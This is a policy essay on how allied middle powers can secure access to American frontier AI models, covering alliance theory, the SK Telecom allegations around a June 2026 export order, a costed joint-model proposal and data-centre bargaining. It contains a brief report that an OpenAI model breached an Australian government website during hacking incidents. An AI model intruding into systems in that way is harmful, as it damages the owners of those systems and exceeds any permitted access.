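An ally without a standing seat can still align with Washington by adopting American policy on AI and China, expecting better access to models in return and hoping that US officials will consider it before they issue the next order. The political scientist Glenn Snyder described the general problem with this choice in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984).

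According to Snyder, a state in an alliance fears both abandonment, in which its ally leaves or fails to help when needed, and entrapment, in which its ally draws it into a conflict over interests it doesn't share or shares only in part. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other. A firm commitment gives the ally less reason to leave, but it also makes the ally bolder and the consequences harder to avoid. The partner that needs the alliance more usually worries more about abandonment, and so accepts more risk of entrapment. Germany backed Austria-Hungary in July 1914 partly because it feared losing its only dependable ally.

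If a state conciliates its ally's opponent, it lowers the risk of being drawn into the ally's conflicts but gives the ally a reason to doubt its loyalty. Snyder later developed the theory in his book *Alliance Politics*, using twenty-two episodes of bargaining between European allies before the First World War.

In AI, abandonment means that a model arrives late or Washington withdraws it, and allies experienced both in 2026. Entrapment mostly means being drawn into the American contest with China. An ally that copies US controls may lose Chinese customers and provoke retaliation from Beijing over a policy it didn't write. An ally can also get caught in a dispute inside the United States, as Australian users of Fable 5 did when Anthropic and the administration disagreed about a safeguard.

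### What alignment asks for

The United States wants its allies to join it in restricting China's access to advanced technology. These restrictions can burden allied companies, including South Korea's chipmakers. Samsung and SK Hynix have factories in China that need American tools, and for some years they had standing exemptions from US export rules, as did Taiwan's TSMC. The Korea Times (2025) reported that Washington was ending these exemptions on 31 December 2025 and had introduced annual approvals. Samsung must therefore plan a factory that will run for decades while relying on US approvals that last only a year.

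Alignment may also require companies to remove Chinese equipment. LG Uplus, one of South Korea's three large telecoms companies, uses Huawei equipment in its wired and wireless networks. If it wanted access to a restricted American model, it would probably have to replace much of that equipment first. In 2023 the Emirati AI company G42 said it would phase out Chinese hardware to keep its American partners. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024.

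American officials also use unpublished criteria to vet the foreign companies that apply for restricted models. And Washington may ask for concessions unrelated to AI, as Britain found when a dispute over food standards and digital taxes stalled its technology deal.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) adds that aligned countries may have to adopt the superpower's standards and values where these conflict with their own preferences. They also lose access to technologies and markets that the rival bloc controls.

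### SK Telecom and the June order

Whether alignment would have helped in June depends on why Washington acted. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues that the administration had domestic cybersecurity in mind and never seriously considered the effect on allies. If so, a more loyal ally would have lost access too. But several news reports linked the order to a Korean company's alleged ties with China. If those reports are right, allies would have a reason to cut such ties.

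The company is SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier and an investor in Anthropic. It was among the roughly 150 organisations that joined Project Glasswing in early June. Samsung also got access, as did SK Telecom's sister company, SK Hynix. Edaily reported that SK Telecom was still testing the model before putting it to use.

The first report of a Chinese connection appeared on 13 June, the day after the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited one unnamed person who said the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the Fable bypass or the export controls.

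Two days later, the Washington Post cited officials who connected the suspicion to an unnamed Korean telecoms company. Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* relayed the Post's account. Anthropic had submitted a list of 111 organisations, which the administration approved. Anthropic then disclosed that about fifty more had access, and took several days to name them. The Korean company was among them and lost its access as soon as officials noticed it.

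Wired then identified the company as SK Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* (2026). In Wired's account, the White House asked Anthropic to revoke the carrier's access, and Anthropic complied immediately, with no threat of export controls at that stage.

SK Telecom denies the allegation, telling Asia Business Daily that there was no basis for linking it with China (*Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*). This is a slight overstatement, because the company had about $1.9 million in Chinese revenue in 2024 and seven employees in the country. It also still lists an investment of roughly $17 million in a joint venture formed in 2004 with the state-owned carrier China Unicom. It once owned about 6.6% of China Unicom but sold that stake in 2009.

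These are tiny sums for a national carrier. Tom's Hardware therefore attributes the American concern to the parent company, SK Group, whose affiliates have extensive interests in Chinese chips and energy. If so, SK Hynix, which has factories in China, should have worried the White House more, yet the reports name only SK Telecom as losing access before 12 June.

Officials mostly gave a different reason for the order. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote publicly that Dario Amodei had refused to fix the bypass in Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official saying much the same. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), citing Politico, reports that officials spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told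 Amodei he was making a bad decision. Anthropic also understood the order to be about the bypass, and its statement that day did not mention China or SK Telecom.

Another reason for caution, which Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* points out, is that Jeff Bezos owns the Washington Post and is also executive chairman of Amazon, whose warning set off the dispute. The Post disclosed this, and its account described Amazon's warning as the final trigger, not the only cause. The timing also calls for caution. Officials told the Post that they had been considering controls for several weeks, but Anthropic announced the Glasswing expansion only ten days before the order. Unless the additional organisations had access well before the announcement, officials were considering controls before SK Telecom could have given them a reason.

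| Claim | Who makes it | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom got access to Mythos | The company | Established |
| The White House had that access revoked | Unnamed sources | Reported by two newsrooms; Anthropic declined to comment |
| SK Telecom has business links with China | Its own filings | Established, but the links are very small |
| Someone in China used Mythos through SK Telecom | No named source | No published evidence |
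| The episode contributed to the June order | Unnamed officials | Plausible but unproven |

Although the allegation was unproven, SK Telecom's market value had fallen by about 10 trillion won by 22 June, according to NewsTomato's *(앤트로픽 쇼크)"파트너십 리스크에 10조 증발까지"…동맹 빛바랜 SKT* (2026), which linked the fall to the controversy. Anthropic seemed less worried about SK Telecom, its investor. On 17 June it opened an office in Seoul and signed a memorandum with the Korean science ministry that named SK Telecom as a local partner. Shin's *Anthropic: "Export Controls Will Be Lifted Soon"* reported that Anthropic's executives would not discuss the allegation at the press conference. When Washington lifted the controls, HuffPost Korea (2026) expected the Korean companies to regain access.

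If the reports are right, SK Telecom suffered both of Snyder's risks at once, getting caught up in the American contest with China and losing access anyway. It could have done little to prevent this because it had so little business in China to give up. SK Group could have sold its Chinese factories, but no phone company needs Mythos enough to justify that.

### The case for alignment

The argument for paying these costs has four premises:

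1. Access to frontier AI matters enough to pay for.
2. Only the United States can supply it to allies.
3. Washington rewards useful partners with access.
4. The reward lasts.

If a government thinks each of the four premises is 80% likely and treats them as independent, it should put the chance that all four hold at 41%. The premises aren't fully independent, and a partial reward may still be worth having, but an ally should examine the least certain of them closely before it gives anything up.

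Frontier access clearly matters for defending networks, for intelligence and in some competitive industries, but open models a few months behind will usually do for ordinary work. Tom Davidson argues in an essay for Forethought that AI needs factories, skilled workers, suppliers and trusted brands before it creates much value, and that most of these are outside the United States. In his view, if AI companies compete on price, much of the gain should go to the owners of these other inputs, so a middle power with frontier access might stay prosperous indefinitely. Davidson presents this as a hope, which would fail if one company got far enough ahead to charge what it liked.

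Events since June support the idea that only the United States can supply the best models. After the cut-off, the Japanese government expanded its contacts with OpenAI and Google, according to a Nikkei report cited by Asia Business Daily. That would protect Japan if only Anthropic were in dispute with Washington. But within two weeks OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the administration's request. The only other developers close to the frontier are Chinese, and an allied cyber agency is unlikely to trust their models with its most sensitive work. The idea is much weaker for a retailer or a translation service.

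The evidence that Washington rewards useful partners with access to models is weak. South Korea makes most of the memory that AI processors need, two of its largest chipmakers had invested in Anthropic, and its government had signed a technology memorandum with the United States. On 26 May its science ministry also joined OpenAI's trusted-access programme for governments. Ko (2026) reported in *US tightens AI export controls, extending restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6* that South Korea still couldn't get GPT-5.6 Sol at launch. The administration approved a wide release less than two weeks later. Australia barred Huawei from its 5G networks in 2018 and joined Pax Silica at the start, but the June order treated Australians the same as everyone else.

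The UAE is the best example of a country that has gained from aligning with the United States. Chatham House considers it a valued partner and "not a vassal state", because it used its money, energy and location to become the first foreign partner in OpenAI's Stargate programme. The United States let it have chips and data centres, but it has no published promise that it will get new models when Americans do. AUKUS members likewise got easier trade in defence technology. So the United States does reward partners, but so far mostly with hardware and military cooperation. Officials arrange these over months or years and have time to consider an ally's record, whereas they decided on the June order within days.

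The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* (2026), an essay published three days after the June order, disputes that the reward will last. It compares the order with US sanctions on a prosecutor at the International Criminal Court, which reportedly interfered with the court's access to technology platforms. In both cases, the essay argues, the government with jurisdiction over a system could cut it off, whatever users and partners had agreed. Australia's minerals and land are valuable, but Australia can't use them to compel the owners of frontier models to reciprocate. The essay calls access that depends on bargaining only "managed dependency" and argues that a country should not rely on it for anything critical.

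Merchant recommends almost the same thing the essay rejects, in almost the same words. She thinks Australia can make its dependence safe enough through contracts and exemptions, whereas the essay calls for domestic control wherever a failure would be intolerable. The essay's claim that access is either available or not is overstated, because in June Anthropic's older models kept working and the newest came back in stages. Domestic control would also be incomplete, since an Australian model would almost certainly run on American chips.

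The objection is still strong for systems that must work every day. A defence department can't wait eighteen days for a dispute in Washington to end. For a law firm or a university, an interruption that long is a nuisance, and a second supplier could cover it. The essay's best advice is to decide which systems can tolerate an interruption before spending money on sovereignty. A country that does this could still buy those systems from the United States.

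Some arrangements with Washington have lasted for decades, including nuclear cooperation with Britain and the base at Pine Gap. But these involve formal agreements and people working together every day, and access to AI models has neither. Chatham House advises aligned countries to seek "informed dependence", with written guarantees, stated conditions for suspension and enough technical staff to switch to an alternative. Leicht is more pessimistic and doubts that any rational economic incentive truly binds the present administration.

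### How the alternatives compare

Chatham House describes four strategies for middle powers. A country can specialise, becoming indispensable in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands did in lithography. It can align, committing itself to a superpower in exchange for access. It can share, pooling money, rules and bargaining power with other countries; the EU is the most developed example. Or it can hedge, combining technology from several suppliers and building national capacity only where it is essential.

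Most alternatives to alignment involve sharing or hedging. The entries below are rough judgements, except for the cost and timing of a joint model, which come from Leicht.

| Option | Strategy | Cost | Time | Likely US response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool chokepoints | Share what members have specialised in | Little public money; high risk of retaliation | Probably a year or more to agree | Private offers to members; pressure on trade and security |
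| Build a joint frontier model | Share | About $500 billion | Two years to a first frontier model, four in all | The same, and possibly limits on chips and coding tools |
| Rely on open or domestic models | Hedge | From a few servers to a national programme | Weeks to a year or two | Little, unless the supplier is Chinese |
| Keep a Chinese option | Hedge | Low at first; potentially the alliance | Weeks for open models, years for supply chains | Stricter vetting, loss of restricted models, perhaps sanctions |

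### Pooling chokepoints

Nam (2026) reported in *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* that, after the June order, commentators urged South Korea to use its place in the chip supply chain as leverage. South Korea would be very exposed if it tried this alone, but the countries with the most to contribute to a coalition may not join one. Leicht doubts that South Korea, Japan or Britain would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees. He considers the EU, Canada and Australia the most likely members.

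That group would have ASML's lithography machines and plenty of minerals, but not Korean memory or most of Japan's specialised materials. It could still do great harm to chipmaking over several years, though it couldn't cause a memory shortage within a month.

Snyder's dilemma would also recur inside the coalition. Each member would fear that another might accept a private offer and leave it to face American retaliation. Leicht gives the example of the United States offering Britain large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls. He proposes that members commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance, so that a defector can't take them back. Chatham House thinks small groups can coordinate more easily than large ones, and that sharing works best when members face a common threat and trust each other.

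A coalition would have a better chance with a modest request. Leicht would use the chokepoints only to keep American chips flowing to the members. He calls this a "coercion shield". The threat would be aimed partly at Nvidia, which needs foreign machines and materials to stay in business and has more influence with the administration than Anthropic does. Washington could comply by doing nothing, whereas a demand for new rights over American models would be much harder to grant and easier to portray to Americans as blackmail.

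### A joint frontier model

Leicht argues that if middle powers can't trust Washington to give them access, and the best models really are decisive, the only adequate answer is to build a frontier model of their own. No middle power could afford this alone, so he proposes that a coalition fund a single company, run by a handful of exceptional researchers and structured like an American lab. Each member government would appoint a senior official to deal with the company. The public would own most of it, as governments once owned much of Airbus.

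| Item | Cost over four years ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| About 3 million AI chips, and data centres for them | 275–300 |
| Rented computers and converted public supercomputers until the data centres open | 25 |
| Electricity, grid improvements and power plants | 13 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| American coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
| Payments to households, industries and host regions to keep political support | 80 |
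| **Total** | **486–511** |

Leicht warns that his numbers could be off by a lot, and some are clearly rough. He allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, although they would cost less than $5 billion over four years at the $5–8 million a year he suggests. His data centres would need 5–6 gigawatts. That capacity would cost about $190–230 billion at the price Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 2, so he has allowed a generous margin for inexperience and high demand. The total is $125 billion a year, or roughly half a percent of the combined output of the EU, Canada and Australia. They could afford it, but they would be betting a huge amount of public money on one company.

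He thinks the project might produce its first model, a few months behind the frontier, within months of opening its first clusters, and a frontier model within two years of launch. The schedule looks optimistic, because Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that even a 100-megawatt site takes a long time to build in most countries. Researchers could start sooner on rented computers, but they would have to compete with the American labs to rent them.

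The United States could obstruct the project by refusing to license the chips, almost all of which would come from Nvidia. The labs could also refuse to sell the coding agents that now do much of the work of AI research, and Anthropic already limits the use of its best models for developing rival frontier models. Leicht would protect the chip supply with the coercion shield, but members could then no longer use the same chokepoints to bargain for access.

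Leicht knows many readers will take his plan as proof that it can't work. He doesn't expect governments to attempt it, and he still recommends access deals and American investment. He thinks an underfunded version would be worse than none.

### Open and domestic models

The cheaper version is a "fast-follower", a developer that stays a few months behind the frontier. Leicht objects that it would help least when a country needed it most, because if Washington cuts off access to the best models, followers can no longer study or distil them and will fall further behind. If Washington doesn't, importing the best models is cheaper than building a follower.

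This leaves out the situation allies faced in 2026, when access was usually good but unreliable. Even a slightly worse open model, run on local servers, can keep a hospital's software working through an eighteen-day interruption. It also gives the ally a better alternative if its next negotiation fails. Leicht concedes some of this and would encourage followers as ordinary economic policy, particularly for companies that want to train a model on private data.

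South Korea is trying a narrower alternative, a domestic cybersecurity model. In August its science ministry received two bids to build one (MLex, *SK Telecom, Naver Cloud teams vie for South Korean cybersecurity AI model*, 2026). SK Telecom led one team, with 13 other organisations, and Naver Cloud led the other, with 32. The government offered the winner ten months' use of advanced processors. The model probably won't match Mythos, but American officials couldn't cut off Korean banks' access to it.

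### Keeping a Chinese option

Under Davidson's plan, middle powers would first help the United States compete with China, and expect the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. He also suggests that they invest in AI companies in return for access guarantees once those companies go public. But he thinks Washington will honour such a bargain only if its partners have an alternative, and China is the only other source of frontier AI. If the United States refused to meet their security needs, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of to American buyers.

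He admits that this is far outside what governments would now consider. It would also be difficult in practice, because American export rules cover much of the equipment in question, and Japan and South Korea rely on American protection. Beijing might not be a more reliable supplier than Washington, especially once an ally had broken with the United States.

The SK Telecom episode suggests that a company can lose access over even weak Chinese links, so an ally might lose American models while preparing for that possibility. Chatham House expects countries that diversify to attract suspicion from all sides, particularly in defence and critical infrastructure. Davidson's proposal for a later stage, in which allies could destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access, would provoke a much stronger reaction.

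Some countries hedge in milder ways. Chatham House considers hedging best suited to states like Japan and Singapore, which have strong technical skills and face no immediate threat to their existence. It describes Japan as combining Nvidia chips and American cloud services with domestic telecoms and Japanese-language models, none of them Chinese. Singapore goes further. In November 2025 its national AI programme released a model for South-East Asian languages built on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A month later Singapore joined Pax Silica. Washington evidently tolerated the use of a downloaded Chinese model in a language project, but it might not tolerate one in a company that wanted access to Mythos.

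### Which alternatives fit with alignment

An ally can easily use open and domestic models while staying aligned with the United States. It can run them as a backup without threatening anyone, and can choose American or European ones for sensitive systems. Using Chinese open models for translation or customer service carries little diplomatic risk, but a company that hopes to join a restricted American programme should probably keep them off the network it wants to protect.

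Pooling is compatible with alignment if allies use it to ask for notice before a restriction or to offer extra supply together, but not if they use it to threaten an embargo. By building a joint frontier model, members would openly declare that they no longer trusted the United States, and they would use up the leverage their chokepoints give them. Governments could still plan for one quietly by working out who would contribute what, so that a plan was ready if restrictions became much worse.

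Actively preparing to supply China would do the most damage. It makes sense only for a country that has already lost access to American AI and doesn't expect to regain it. South Korea would find it hardest to keep all its options open, because its chipmakers need Washington's approval each year to equip their factories in China.

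## How leverage is lost through neglect

An ally that prepared to supply China would be giving up its standing in Washington deliberately. An ally can also lose leverage without quarrelling with anyone, in four ways:

- It asks for nothing while the other side's need is greatest.
- It delivers too slowly, and the company builds somewhere else.
- It lets its contribution become easy to replace.
- It fails to maintain the people and institutions that would use the leverage.

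Inattention to AI and slow grid connections often go together. A government with nobody following AI closely won't know what to ask for, and a company that waits years for a grid connection may find another site.

### What a better rival or a late request costs

In the invented bargain, a host country and a lab each gained $1.75 billion a year by trading a site for guaranteed access. The same example can show how much some of these mistakes cost. Suppose another country speeds up its permits, so that the value of the lab's next-best site rises from $4 billion to $5.5 billion a year.

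1. The lab's gain before any payment is the value of the host's site, minus the cost of the guarantee, minus the next-best site: 6 − 0.5 − 5.5 = 0.
2. The host's gain before any payment is still 5 − 1 − 2 = 2.
3. The joint gain falls from 3.5 to 2, so each side gets 1.00.

The host's site is as good as before, but the host now has to pay the lab 1 a year to sign, up from 0.25. Slow delivery can do the same damage. If delays cut the value of the host's site from 6 to 4.5 while the rival site stayed at 4, each side would again gain 1.

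Now suppose the next-best site is worth 4, and the host approves the lab's site free of charge, then asks for guaranteed access. The host can't revoke the approval.

1. The lab already has a site worth 6. The host has ordinary access worth 2, minus the hosting cost of 1, which leaves 1. These are their new outside options.
2. The guarantee is worth 3 more to the host than ordinary access and costs the lab 0.5. The joint gain is 2.5, or 1.25 each.
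3. The host ends up with 1 + 1.25 = 2.25, only 0.25 more than if it had never hosted anything. The lab ends up with 6 + 1.25 = 7.25, which is 3.25 more than its next-best site.

| What the host does | Host's gain | Lab's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the site | 0 | 0 |
| Trades the site for guaranteed access | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Makes the same trade after the rival site improves to 5.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
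| Approves the site free, then bargains for access | 0.25 | 3.25 |
| Approves the site free and never asks | −1.00 | 2.00 |

By asking late, the host loses 1.5, which is exactly what it should have charged for the site. A plain lease creates a joint gain of 1, and the lab would have to pay the host 1.5 to split that gain equally. A host that collected this rent could negotiate access later and still gain 1.75 in total. In this simple model, then, the host loses because it gives the site away, and the order of the two negotiations does no harm by itself. Rules that made the lab cover the whole cost of hosting would recover 1 of the missing 1.5.

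### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay*, his 1971 book on multinational companies, the economist Raymond Vernon described cases in which a host government gains by waiting, which he called the obsolescing bargain. Before a company opens a mine, it can go to another country, so the government offers generous terms. Once the company has invested and the mine is profitable, the government can raise taxes or demand a share. The company will often accept because it can't move the mine.

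Suppose the host in the example could credibly threaten to close the finished site, and that moving would leave the lab with only 2 a year while it built a replacement. The completed deal is worth 9.5 to the two sides together, and each would get 2 without it. They would split the remaining 5.5 equally, giving the host 4.75, compared with 3.75 if it had settled at the start. Waiting until the site is built therefore leaves the host 1 better off if the lab believes the threat and 1.5 worse off if it doesn't.

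Vernon's argument fits a data centre best when the AI company paid for the building with its own money, the site is busy, and a replacement would take years. The host can then raise the price of electricity or tax the site more heavily without threatening to close it.

The argument is weaker where the equipment wears out quickly. Chips make up most of a site's cost and need replacing after about four years, so a company that feels badly treated can keep running the old ones and install the next generation elsewhere. The host can bargain again only if the new chips need something from it, such as a larger grid connection.

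The developer's remote control of its models weakens the host further. Seizing a data centre would give a government the computers but not the right to run the lab's models on them, whereas seizing a mine gives it the ore. Merchant notes that the developer usually keeps the weights and can restrict access from abroad. She calls even a copy of a closed model on the host's own secure computers a depreciating asset, because the host needs the developer's cooperation for every new version.

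Australia has an additional reason not to rely on Vernon. In his June 2026 speech *Data Centres*, Andrew Charlton, then assistant minister for the digital economy, said investors mainly feared that a $10 billion site might become stranded during its thirty-year life. He listed political stability among Australia's attractions. Australia is therefore attracting companies partly by promising not to impose harsher terms after they have built. Hybrid Horizons' *Australia’s AI Strategy Is Australia* reports that in July the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said new standards would not apply to data centres already under construction because "You can't retrofit". The essay also argues that bargaining power of this kind "peaks before approval and decays afterwards", which is right for a country that has ruled out changing the terms later.

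### Stargate in the UAE and Norway

In 2025, before Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, OpenAI announced Stargate data-centre projects in the UAE, Norway and Britain. Leicht says the UAE and Norway projects were negotiated without guarantees of access, and OpenAI's announcements support this.

The UAE's deal came first, in May. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, the partners would build a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE would invest in American Stargate sites and become the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) reported that the entire population would also get free ChatGPT Plus subscriptions, but OpenAI's announcement did not promise this. Free subscriptions would not have amounted to access parity, because a subscriber can still get a new model months after Americans do.

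It would be unfair to call this neglect, because the Emiratis were still struggling to get the chips and asked for what they needed most at the time. In *The Awareness Gap*, written after the repeal of the diffusion rule, Leicht calls their negotiation the only serious AI diplomacy by a middle power that had been even partly public. They have also kept their side of the deal, with the first 200 megawatts running on schedule. In November, Lee (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that there were new agreements with OpenAI, and talks about a financing round of $20–30 billion that regional funds might join. The UAE could ask for access parity as a condition of that money.

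Norway's project followed later that year. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* described a 230-megawatt site near Narvik that would have 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Nscale and the Norwegian investor Aker would own it equally. They would try to give Norwegian start-ups and researchers priority access to its computing power, which is different from access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI only welcomed "the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", meaning a customer for the capacity.

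OpenAI never signed a contract with Nscale. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported in April that Microsoft would rent 30,000 additional chips at the site. Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* reported that OpenAI then planned to rent capacity there through Microsoft because it was cheaper. OpenAI could use Norwegian electricity without promising Norway anything. Vernon's argument would not have helped, because a prospective tenant has not invested in the building. If nobody had taken the space, Aker and Nscale would have borne the loss.

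The Norwegian government could have made its help with permits or power conditional on a promise of access to the models of any AI company that used the site, including one that rented through Microsoft. But few governments saw a reason to ask for this in 2025, when American models were on open sale and a guarantee might have seemed unnecessary.

### Why OpenAI paused Stargate UK

In Britain, delivery was slow and expensive. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (September 2025) presented the project as a way to run OpenAI's models on British computers for public services, finance and national security. OpenAI said it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 over time. It did not promise Britain particular models or release dates.

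OpenAI paused its Stargate UK data center project on 9 April 2026, two days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI said it would proceed when "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs*, 2026).

The statement did not identify the regulation. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* reports that OpenAI was particularly concerned about copyright, and Leicht gives the same reason. TechRadar's *OpenAI halts £31 billion Stargate UK project over rising energy costs* mentions copyright only as a possible reason, noting that the British government had recently reversed its position after protests from artists such as Elton John and Dua Lipa.

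OpenAI also had its own reasons. Bloomberg reported that it was cutting back its spending plans before a stock-market listing. *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026), published in July, reports that the company had apparently not visited a key site before announcing the project. Britain might have lost the project even with cheap electricity and a copyright law that OpenAI liked.

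The lost leverage was probably small. Nscale planned to put 23,040 chips in a 50-megawatt data centre at Loughton, in Essex. At that ratio, 8,000 chips would need about 17 megawatts, less than 2% of the gigawatt that Leicht thinks could secure access parity. Even 31,000 chips would need about 67 megawatts.

Loughton, a separate project from Stargate UK, is a clearer example of a host delivering too slowly. Microsoft was to be the main tenant, and the first chips were due in early 2027. *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026) reported in October that Microsoft had withdrawn after the expected date for grid power slipped to the 2030s. DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex* confirmed the withdrawal. A British minister could hardly have demanded a guarantee in exchange for a site that would have no grid connection until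 then.

### Australia and the gas boom

At least one Australian minister, Charlton, understands the danger of asking late. In his speech, he compared data centres with natural gas. Australia built up its gas exports before securing supplies for its own people, and households and factories then paid more for Australian gas. The government is now reserving some gas for domestic use, a decade after the damage was done. In Charlton's words, Australia "let the boom set the terms". He said it had leverage over data centres "now, at the start" and should use it before companies invested.

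The Australian Government's *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers*, published in March 2026, is mostly about electricity. The government expects data centres to bring new renewable supply, pay their full share of network costs, and reduce demand when the grid is under strain. It also expects large computing providers to give Australian start-ups, small businesses, researchers and charities access to computing "on favourable terms". It offers priority in federal assessments to proposals that meet these expectations. None of the five expectations covers access to frontier models.

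Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026) reports that the standards Albanese announced in July would require large sites to put as much power into the grid as they take out. Hybrid Horizons points out that the rules on energy and water are becoming law, while favourable access to computing is still only a request. In the example's terms, Australia is recovering the cost of hosting and leaving most of the profit to the companies.

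The essay suggests copying the gas policy by requiring each large project to reserve some computing capacity for Australians. But unlike gas, reserved computing capacity is worth much less if Washington or the lab withholds the best model. The reservation would therefore have to cover models as well as chips.

Australia also has less time than it had with gas. It could correct its gas policy after ten years because the gas fields were still in Australia. An AI company can put its next data centre in another country within two or three years, and Australia has plenty of competition. By Merchant's count, the big American cloud companies have disclosed commitments of about US$36.2 billion in India, US$18.1 billion in Japan and US$16.5 billion in Australia.

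Other Australian states can be rivals too. Hybrid Horizons reports that Albanese wanted national standards partly to stop the states bidding against each other. If a lab's next-best site is in New South Wales, Queensland's offer is worth less to it, and Canberra may lose the chance to ask for anything. The Grattan Institute explains that Albanese also wants new data centres to run on renewable electricity, while Queensland and the Northern Territory want to supply them from state-owned gas and coal plants. The leaders issued a joint statement that let each claim a win but left the rules unclear.

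The queue for power is growing. At the end of March, eleven large data centres with a combined maximum demand of 5.4 gigawatts were in the national market operator's connection process. Charlton counted 44 projects seeking 11 gigawatts in New South Wales alone, though he expected some would never be built. Companies want to come, which gives Australia leverage, but they may leave before Australia uses it if they have to wait as long as Microsoft did at Loughton.

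In November Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator, mandatory reporting of security breaches and independent checks of frontier models. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) linked the plan to recent hacking incidents, including one in which an OpenAI model breached an Australian government website. Because these rules would apply to the models themselves, they could give Australia a reason to request early access for its testers. But they would not require a lab to sell a model in Australia, and a slow check could make Australians wait longer for it than Americans.

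### Copyright as a bargaining chip

Suspending copyright for AI training is the most valuable legal concession that Australia has so far refused to make. In October 2025 the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, confirmed that the government would not do so and preferred a licensing system. The Strategist's *Australia’s copyright framework is a sovereign AI decision* (2026) calls this position principled but "a strategic liability", because a developer can't practically negotiate with thousands or millions of rights holders. The essay recommends a collective licence, like those that let radio stations play music without contacting every songwriter.

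Albanese defended the refusal in July. He said no company should train on Australian books, music, art or news without the artist's control, and that "anything less is theft." An interviewer asked whether he would let Anthropic walk away from a reported A$21.6 billion search for Australian computing capacity. He replied that Australia's other advantages would keep the investment coming.

He seems to have been right about inference. Anthropic agreed to take space in Queensland two months later, without a copyright exception. The refusal may still deter companies from training models in Australia. Merchant considers training the more valuable business and thinks the first country to become a training hub could keep that position for decades.

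Australia protected creators deliberately, but its slow work on licensing afterwards looks more like neglect. By July, nine months after Rowland's announcement, it still had no settled way to license or disclose training material, and no cheap way for a writer to enforce a claim. This left writers with a right that was hard to use, and the government with no workable licence to offer a lab in return for access.

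### The people who have to ask

Leicht blames much of this on officials who underestimate AI. In *The Awareness Gap* he notes that the diffusion rule caused little public reaction in the countries it affected. He also predicted that Washington might next restrict who could use frontier models through APIs, which is close to what happened in June 2026. He thinks visits from AI company heads don't help much, because officials suspect them of exaggerating to sell their products. He wants trusted parts of the US government to explain the technology to allies instead.

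Australia, Britain and Norway were in the favoured group under the diffusion rule and had little reason to complain, so their silence doesn't prove ignorance. But governments that saw no need to defend that status in 2025 had nothing to cite when the US Commerce Department restricted models a year later. Britain had a similar problem in 1946, when Congress ended most nuclear cooperation without knowing what Roosevelt had promised.

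Expertise also costs money every year. Merchant puts the Australian AI Safety Institute's budget at A$7.5 million a year, compared with about A$132 million for Britain's AISI. Ten governments now belong to the international network of such institutes, so a small general-purpose one offers Washington little that it can't get elsewhere. Merchant recommends a focus on national security, which would set Australia's institute apart, but she warns that another Five Eyes member could take that role first.

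Staff also matter after an agreement is signed, because someone has to check the service. Suppose the host in the example signs at the start and pays its 0.25, but nobody checks. The lab gives its customers slower responses and lower usage limits, so the access is worth 3.5 instead of 5. The host's gain drops from 1.75 to 0.25, the same as if it had approved the site without conditions and asked for access later. Australia's new Office of AI, in the prime minister's department, could do this checking, but its work so far has mostly concerned domestic matters such as copyright, energy and planning.

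### Neglect and considered refusal

A government can have good reasons to turn down a data centre. Charlton cites the main grid in the eastern United States, where the independent market monitor attributed 63% of one year's surge in capacity prices to data centres. Households and other customers paid more than $9 billion as a result. In Sydney, a proposal at Lane Cove West drew 374 objections and nine submissions in support. Residents worried about noise, diesel generators and a large building about 160 metres from a primary school. Leicht tends to play down such concerns, and told 80,000 Hours that a data centre is "just like a box with a computer in it". But a guarantee of frontier access would not reduce the noise for people living nearby.

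In the worked example, the host does better by refusing the site than by approving it free and never asking for access. Refusing is also right whenever the full cost of hosting exceeds 4.5, because then no division of the gains can leave both sides better off. A government that counts noise, higher bills and the loss of creators' rights might reasonably estimate a cost that high.

A government makes a considered refusal when it knows what it is giving up, explains its reasons and decides when to revisit the question. Singapore stopped approving data centres in 2019 because it was short of land and power. It used the pause to set better terms, and when approvals resumed, companies had to compete on efficiency and clean energy. Ireland also stopped new connections around Dublin, but only after data centres had passed 10% of national electricity demand and the local grid could take no more,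 so it had no capacity left to trade.

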